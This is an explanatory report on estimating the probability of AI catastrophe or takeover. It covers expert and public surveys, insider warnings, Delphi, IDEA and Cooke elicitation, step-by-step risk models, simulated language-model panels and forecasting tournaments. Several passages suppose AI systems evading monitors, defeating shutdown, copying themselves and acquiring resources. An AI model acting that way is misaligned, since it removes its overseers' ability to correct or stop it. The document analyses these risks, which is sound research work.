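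*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security officials by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. An official who would accept a 0.1% risk and one who would accept 20% could both be in the 61%, so the result is weak evidence of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. The survey closed before several incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of AI models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, expected these incidents would have changed the answers.

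### People who already work on the problem

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before the meeting, its attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

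The question does not mention AI, so it would be misleading to quote the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of an AI takeover". One respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction alone below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad. The attendees also wanted more effort to go into preventing people from seizing power with AI's help, and leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by AI itself. Disempowerment by a human dictator may therefore account for some of the 25%.

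The sample matters even more than the wording. People build careers around existential risk because they have concluded that it is large enough to justify doing so. Someone who studied the same arguments and arrived at 0.1% would probably have chosen another job, and would not have been at the summit. Commentators on the results noted that researchers who focus on the present-day harms of AI rarely attend such events, and might have lowered the median. They also noted that there may have been too few campaigners for a pause in AI development, and that more of them might have raised it. Still, the sample almost certainly leans towards higher estimates than AI researchers as a whole would give.

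An event at Harvard University shows how large this effect can be. Its organisers asked the audience almost the same extinction question that AI Impacts had used in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the speakers began, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had no obvious advantage in expertise over researchers who publish at the top AI conferences, but its members had all chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. Two years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

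AI researchers are a self-selected group too. They chose to build the technology, and many make a living from it, which may lower their estimates of the risk. A researcher who became convinced in 2020 that AI would kill everyone might have left the field and stopped publishing, so AI Impacts would not have invited them to take its survey.

### The public

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

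The pollster Public First put a similar question to 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline's majority depends on the last group, since only 37% saw more than a moderate risk. A researcher's public warning about extinction had dominated the news for the previous few days, which may have raised the figures. However, it cannot fully explain the majority, because YouGov had found one eleven months earlier.

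Pollsters can weight a sample to match the country's ages and regions, but it is harder to correct for the effect of asking people to pick an answer about something they may never have considered. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many Americans evidently use AI while telling pollsters that it may destroy humanity, so some may not hold that view very firmly.

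Polls about policy vary with the alternatives on offer:

- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch, a safeguard whose costs are easy to overlook.
- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams. Because the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the figure cannot show how many people want each.
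- Public First set a pause to reduce risks against continued development for the sake of its benefits. Support for a pause was 48%, with 31% for continuing.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These results help predict what governments will do. They are almost no evidence of how likely a takeover is, since most respondents have no special knowledge of AI.

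### What individuals have said

The warning that dominated the news came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building an AI model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He also said that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

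Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but said that present models posed little risk.

Other insiders spoke up at about the same time. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction, and called this "ridiculously high". Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", and added that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) listed Clark's post alongside Coxon's, but Clark expressed doubt and made no prediction.

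Paul Christiano's language became more specific over the autumn. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he was giving numbers and conditions, such as an even chance of a takeover within three years if development continues at full speed. Readers can eventually check the November estimates against events, but "meaningful" could describe 2% or 40%.

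*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected estimates of what insiders call "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a doomsday-scale catastrophe. They ranged from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10–25%, and Elon Musk about 20%. Averaging these figures makes little sense because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has said 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

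### Signed statements

The best-known joint statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023. Its single sentence calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could sign it. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing that statement shows support for a policy, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk either.

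In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement had 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked for the option of slowing down, not an immediate slowdown, which makes the statement easier to sign.

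Signed statements have no response rate, because nobody records how many people read one and declined to sign, or why. Some may have thought it alarmist, others too weak, and others may have been afraid of annoying their employer. A long list of names shows that a view has informed supporters, but not how common the view is.

### Do insiders exaggerate to sell their products?

In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders talk about AI killing humanity to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying.

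It is reasonable to suspect AI companies of self-interest when they warn about superintelligence or call for a slowdown. A company whose investors expect it to build superintelligence benefits when the public thinks superintelligence is close. Leading companies may also benefit from a general slowdown, which would make it harder for rivals to catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called American companies' appeals a "Cold War tactic". A company also risks little by calling for a general slowdown if it expects nobody to slow down. Connor Martin, in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

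Marketing is a much poorer explanation for the employees' statements. Coxon gave up his job and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while publicly giving a more than one-in-ten chance that the technology it builds will kill everyone. Such statements also encourage regulation that few marketing departments would want. The bill in the Data for Progress poll, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

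Some of these beliefs are also older than the products. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, before Anthropic existed or there was a chatbot to advertise. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, university and industry researchers both gave median estimates of at least 5%. Academics would have less reason to share the concern if it were mainly a sales technique.

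Sincere insiders can still be wrong, and the most visible ones are not a random sample. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to post about it, and such a post would be unlikely to draw 110 million views. People who were already worried are also more likely to join a safety team, so the head of one will tend to have a higher estimate of the risk than the average employee.

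Worried insiders also stay quiet because they may lose income, colleagues and influence over the systems that worry them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers at other companies made the same promise. The pledge has this condition because a researcher who stopped alone would bear the full personal loss and barely slow development. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which discusses an older survey of safety researchers, suggests that risk estimates may also skew low when people attach their names to them.

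Coxon made a similar claim about senior staff, who he said "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. This is one person's account of what others believe, and his colleagues may have spoken more freely about their fears to him because he shared them. An anonymous survey of everyone at the leading companies, with a published response rate, would test the claim fairly directly.

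Insiders who play down the risk have commercial interests too. LeCun founded AMI Labs, an AI company that strict rules on AI development could hurt. That isn't a reason to dismiss his view, just as Anthropic's commercial interests aren't a reason to dismiss Hubinger's. LeCun was also sceptical of AI takeover fears long before he founded the company.

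## How do structured methods turn expert opinions into a probability?

Structured elicitation requires more of experts than an ordinary survey, and some methods include a test. An analyst then combines the experts' answers by a fixed rule. In late 2025, a panel that followed such a procedure estimated that each of 18 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This result is one of the most alarming in the field, and it depends heavily on how the organisers defined a catastrophe, chose the experts and averaged their answers.

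### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They questioned a group of experts several times and gave them controlled feedback about the group's opinions between questionnaires.

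In a typical Delphi study, that feedback is an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which experts whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's could defend or reconsider them. At the end, the organisers report a statistic, such as the median, so the experts don't have to negotiate a common text.

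Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior, and find it awkward to take back something they have said aloud. But it does not remove all social pressure. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions usually converged strongly between rounds. Some experts may have changed their answers because they read a good argument, and others because they disliked disagreeing with the group. The final answers look the same either way, so a narrow spread at the end of a Delphi study is poor evidence that the group is right.

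### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a newer variant of Delphi, named after its four stages.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies between the first two.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see how their answers compare, clear up differences over what the question means, and challenge each other's evidence.
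3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

The experts don't have to agree at any stage. For example, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in biotechnology, and sought a shared understanding of terms but no consensus on the scores.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperatures and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and both improved after participants held a discussion and answered again.

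Choosing the best individual in advance is difficult. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly. AI risk panels choose their members largely by such credentials. The reef experiment also differs greatly from forecasting an AI takeover, because monitoring programmes had measured similar quantities for years. It is good evidence that IDEA helps people use what they know, but it can't show that the method makes up for missing knowledge.

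### Cooke's classical model

If credentials are a poor guide, an analyst can test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for this in 1991. The experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

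Calleo (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For an expert who has answered *N* seed questions, the analyst computes

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the share of true answers that should fall in bin *k*, and *s*ₖ is the share that did. A perfect match gives *T* = 0. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst reads from a standard distribution (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). A second score, *I*, measures how informative the expert is, and is higher for someone who gives narrow ranges. The weight of expert *e* is then

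*w*ₑ ∝ *C*ₑ × *I*ₑ if *C*ₑ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off α excludes badly calibrated experts. The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined group the best score on the seed questions, then averages the remaining experts' distributions using the weights.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 20 seed questions. The truth falls in Anna's four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which matches the expected counts exactly, so her *C* is 1. Ben is overconfident. The truth falls in his bins 4, 6, 6 and 4 times, so his outer limits enclose only 12 of the answers instead of the expected 18. This gives him a *T* of about 12.4 and a *C* of about 0.006. Even if Ben's narrow ranges make him twice as informative, Anna gets about 99% of the weight. One or two experts can therefore largely determine the model's result.

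It is hard to establish whether the weighting improves on a plain average. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison scored each method by the product of calibration and information. Cooke's method uses the same product to set its weights, so the comparison may have favoured it.

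Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses, and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so experts may not get the best score by stating their honest beliefs. Calleo adds that the calculation treats seed questions as independent when their answers often share a cause. An expert who fails to foresee a recession that moves ten economic indicators has made one mistake but is penalized for ten. In Calleo's simulations, shared causes made as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts fail a test that only 5% should fail.

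Using seed questions to test experts' accuracy would raise serious problems for AI. An analyst would probably choose questions that resolve soon, such as next year's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). A single surprise in the pace of progress would push most of those answers in the same direction. And an expert who predicts benchmark scores well might have no special insight into whether AI systems will seize power.

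### Five experts, three answers

Even without weights, the analyst has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five experts put the probability of some event at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their answers is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

A third rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not: *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). The analyst multiplies the five experts' odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

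*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄ × *o*₅)^(1/5), and pooled probability = *G* / (1 + *G*)

Here the odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1, so their geometric mean, *G*, is about 0.036 and the pooled probability is about 3.5%. The same five opinions could therefore produce a headline of "one in eight" or "one in 29", depending on how they are pooled.

| Rule | Original answers | If the lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | If the highest rises from 50% to 90% |
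|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if the lowest estimate falls a hundredfold, but it is very sensitive to the highest estimate. With the geometric mean of odds, moving one expert's estimate from 0.1% to 1% changes the result by about the same factor as moving it from 1% to 10%. That is reasonable if the experts are all making rough estimates of the same quantity, and the method has some support from forecasting questions with known outcomes. However, if a single expert answers zero, the group's result is also zero.

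*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean instead. Its example is two experts who say 1% and 10% when you have no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The mean is exactly right if one of the experts must be correct and each is equally likely to be. In the five-person example, if there is a one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right, the risk is at least 10% (0.2 × 50%), however low the other estimates are. No rule is best for every panel, but a study of AI risk should at least report results from more than one, because expert opinions differ so widely.

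### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to apply these methods to AI. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. About 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

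The team asked about 24 kinds of risk, from biased algorithms to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk in their own area of expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations would continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

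In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. In the second, only five remained above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
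| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as averages of personal beliefs, not measured frequencies. They give a 95% interval for each average, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval estimates how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts. It doesn't mean the true risk has a 95% chance of lying in that range.

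The team deliberately kept its description of the "pragmatic mitigations" in the second column short, and acknowledged that participants may have imagined quite different policies. A government therefore cannot use the drop from 17% to 9% to estimate how much any particular law would help.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The study counted any of ten kinds of harm as a catastrophe, including more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, a continental power failure, "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy. Participants gave a single probability covering all ten, so readers can't work out the chance of more than a million deaths from the results. Two participants who both answered 15% may have been thinking of different harms, such as a pandemic and large financial losses from cybercrime.

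These harms are not equally bad. A million deaths and $100 billion would be equivalent only if a life were worth $100,000, far less than rich countries usually assume when they decide how much to spend on safety. The scale is also inconsistent, because it describes a financial catastrophe as "economic collapse" but starts the range at $100 billion, which the world economy could absorb. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that without causing economic collapse. Participants who went by the description would give lower probabilities than those who went by the dollar figure.

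Saeri and colleagues discuss several of these problems. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some risks already do more damage than that every year. They did not adjust the level below, "severe", which ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls between the two levels. They also suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

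The 24 categories also overlap, and several are causes of the others. If an AI system helped somebody build a biological weapon, the disaster could belong under dangerous capabilities or weapons. It could also count towards competition and "governance failure" if the developer had released the system carelessly to beat a rival and regulators had failed to intervene.

Combining the 18 figures would therefore be a mistake. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if the categories mostly described the same few disasters, the chance of at least one might be only slightly higher than the largest single figure, about 22%. The panel did not estimate the combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one from their results.

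### The rating for AI with its own goals

The category closest to AI takeover is AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The panel put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at about 17%, or 9% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report the 9% and an eight-point fall, which together imply the 17%. An AI takeover would count as such a catastrophe, but so would a misaligned trading program losing $100 billion, so it would be wrong to summarize the study as "Experts see a 17% chance of AI takeover by 2030".

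The comments participants exchanged in the final round show how much they disagreed. Some thought AI systems had no real goals and could not acquire them with current designs. Others thought a catastrophe was unlikely but would unfold quickly if it began. Misalignment was among the risks for which their estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes differed most. A mean of 17% does not show that disagreement, because it could come from a panel that mostly answers 15–20% or from one in which a fifth of the members answer 70% and the rest answer 4%. The team has published its data, so other researchers can check which of these the panel more closely resembles.

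### Who took part, and who paid

To qualify, participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or other participants recommended, 163 (20%) took part. The remaining participants, apparently about 100, came through professional networks or a public form open to self-nomination, and the team could not calculate a response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

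Restricting people to their own specialities probably adds to this self-selection, as at the Summit on Existential Security. About 125 participants claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals. Another question partly avoids the problem, because all 272 could choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by concentration of power and disinformation. AI pursuing its own goals was not in the top five.

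Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported, and the core team declared no competing interests. Two of the bank's employees are among the many participants credited as authors. The bank has no obvious reason to want a high figure for misalignment. Because it uses AI but doesn't develop the leading models, it might have preferred experts to hold developers and regulators responsible for the risks. The experts did so, but one would expect a panel of AI governance specialists to reach that conclusion anyway.

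The recruitment and the threshold are more important reasons for caution than the funding. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their definition of catastrophe required some 800 million deaths. A threshold 800 times higher should produce much lower estimates, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### Splitting a scenario into steps

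An expert asked for the probability of a whole catastrophe has to imagine every stage at once. Engineers usually estimate the parts separately instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The study's analysts worked backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it (a fault tree), and forwards from an initial fault through the safety systems that might stop it (an event tree). They then estimated a probability for each part.

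Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this approach to AI at the research organisation SaferAI. They have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where the model is roughly

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) × damage per success

and each *p* is the chance of completing one stage of the attack. They begin by estimating these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then follow the IDEA protocol to estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score. Because every estimate is a range, a computer picks a value from each, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage.

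Splitting the question into steps lets specialists each answer the part they know about. Two people who disagree about the overall probability can find out which step they disagree about, and when a new model appears, analysts can revise the affected steps and keep the rest. Developers can also test some of the steps, though not a whole takeover. For example, they can measure whether a model detects that it is being tested, or how often it gets past a monitor.

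Errors that look modest at each step can change the final estimate tenfold. Suppose a takeover requires five steps and an analyst gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these chances gives a total of about 3%. At 60% per step the total is 8%, and at 80% it is 33%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of evading its monitors and a 10% chance of defeating an attempt to shut it down. Multiplying gives a 1% chance of both. But a system that has evaded its monitors is probably unusually capable, so its chance of defeating the shutdown may be far above 10%. If the same ability were enough for both, the chance of both would be close to 10%. Bayesian networks can represent such links, but they need many more estimates. A step that depends on five earlier yes-or-no events requires 32 probabilities, one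 for each combination.

The biggest omission may be the scenarios that nobody thinks of. Jackson and colleagues point out that the engineering methods assume people can list the main ways a system might fail. That assumption works reasonably well for a reactor, but general-purpose AI can do many things in many settings. A careful estimate for one route to takeover leaves out the others, so it is closer to a minimum than to a total. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but not diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual disempowerment would presumably fall outside its scope for the same reason.

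In its Code of Practice, the European Union asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art is.

### Replacing the panel with language models

A risk model with a hundred parts needs a hundred rounds of elicitation, and few people understand both AI and a specialist subject such as ransomware. Murray and colleagues have therefore tried using language models to make the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole Delphi process in *Scalable Delphi*. They gave five copies of a language model different personas, such as a malware analyst or a security researcher, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarised the arguments, and the five then answered again.

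Lorenz and Fritz first tested single-round panels on questions with known answers. The panel received the success rates of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had to estimate the rate for one more agent. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, which suggests the models were using relevant knowledge about the agents.

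The simulated panels' estimates were also fairly close to those of human panels. Two groups of human experts had estimated how likely an attacker would be to build working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. The two groups' estimates differed by 17 points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from the first group's by only 5. In a study of ransomware, the models' written reasoning showed that their estimates of ransom payments were oddly low because they had interpreted an ambiguous question in an unintended way. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panel again, which would have been expensive with people.

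The models and human experts agreed less where the answers were most uncertain. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' estimates were about half the human experts' median. The models' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true answers to the benchmark questions only 39–80% of the time.

The personas added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after reading the summary, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel of five, and their final agreement is almost worthless as evidence. A better simulated panel would combine models from several developers and report the spread of their first answers.

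None of these tests closely resembles estimating the risk of AI takeover. Estimating a missing benchmark score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating the chance of something unprecedented, and there is no answer to check a takeover estimate against. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of what people have written about AI risk, quite possibly including the surveys and open letters, so a simulated panel's estimate of 10% might only repeat the views of the experts it was supposed to replace.

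## Why do AI specialists and skilled forecasters disagree so widely?

In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion, with bonuses for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap. Later projects have found that the two groups now expect AI to advance at about the same speed, and that even firm sceptics see a substantial chance that it will eventually do great harm. The groups disagree more about how soon that harm could happen, what advanced AI systems would try to do, and whether a theoretical argument is good evidence about the future.

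### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included AI researchers, people with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study threats to humanity. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and discussed them in teams.

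Forecasters won't live to be rewarded for accurate forecasts about 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted other participants' answers. They also included dozens of shorter-run questions so that researchers can later check whether the people who did well on those had unusual views about the long run.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
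|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The first two rows show the answers of AI specialists, and the last two show the answers of specialists in all the fields covered. The two sets of answers are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, apparently speaking from memory, gave 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction caused by AI.

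The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes specialists and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. Specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, according to figures that readers discussed below the announcement. The specialists' estimate was therefore about seven times as high for nuclear war, compared with about eight times as high for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so some of the disagreement about AI may be a more general disagreement about how fragile civilisation is.

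Few people changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would make the same forecasts. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the worried participants were used to being around people who agreed with them.

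The format may also have contributed to the disagreement. Several participants said in comments below the announcement that they had struggled to learn much from written threads. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast.

### The search for cruxes

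The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by giving a smaller group more time and help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, took part alongside eleven people who were seriously concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

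The participants were forecasting the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they decided that such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met this definition.

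The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers built in most of the gap between the groups from the start, by choosing sceptics who had given less than 1% in the tournament and looking for concerned participants who would give more than 10%. It would therefore be wrong to report 0.12% and 20% as the views of superforecasters and experts in general.

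Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the new attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments seem to have had little influence on them. Yet both sides could state the other's case well. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the best opposing arguments largely matched what its opponents had written themselves.

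People in adversarial collaborations often keep their beliefs, though perhaps not to this degree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a new experiment together, whereas the 22 forecasters had no experiment that could test their forecasts for 2100.

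They looked instead for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened. The table shows the median answers to five of the most informative questions. The two groups' starting estimates of the risk were 0.1% and 25%.

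| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
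| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

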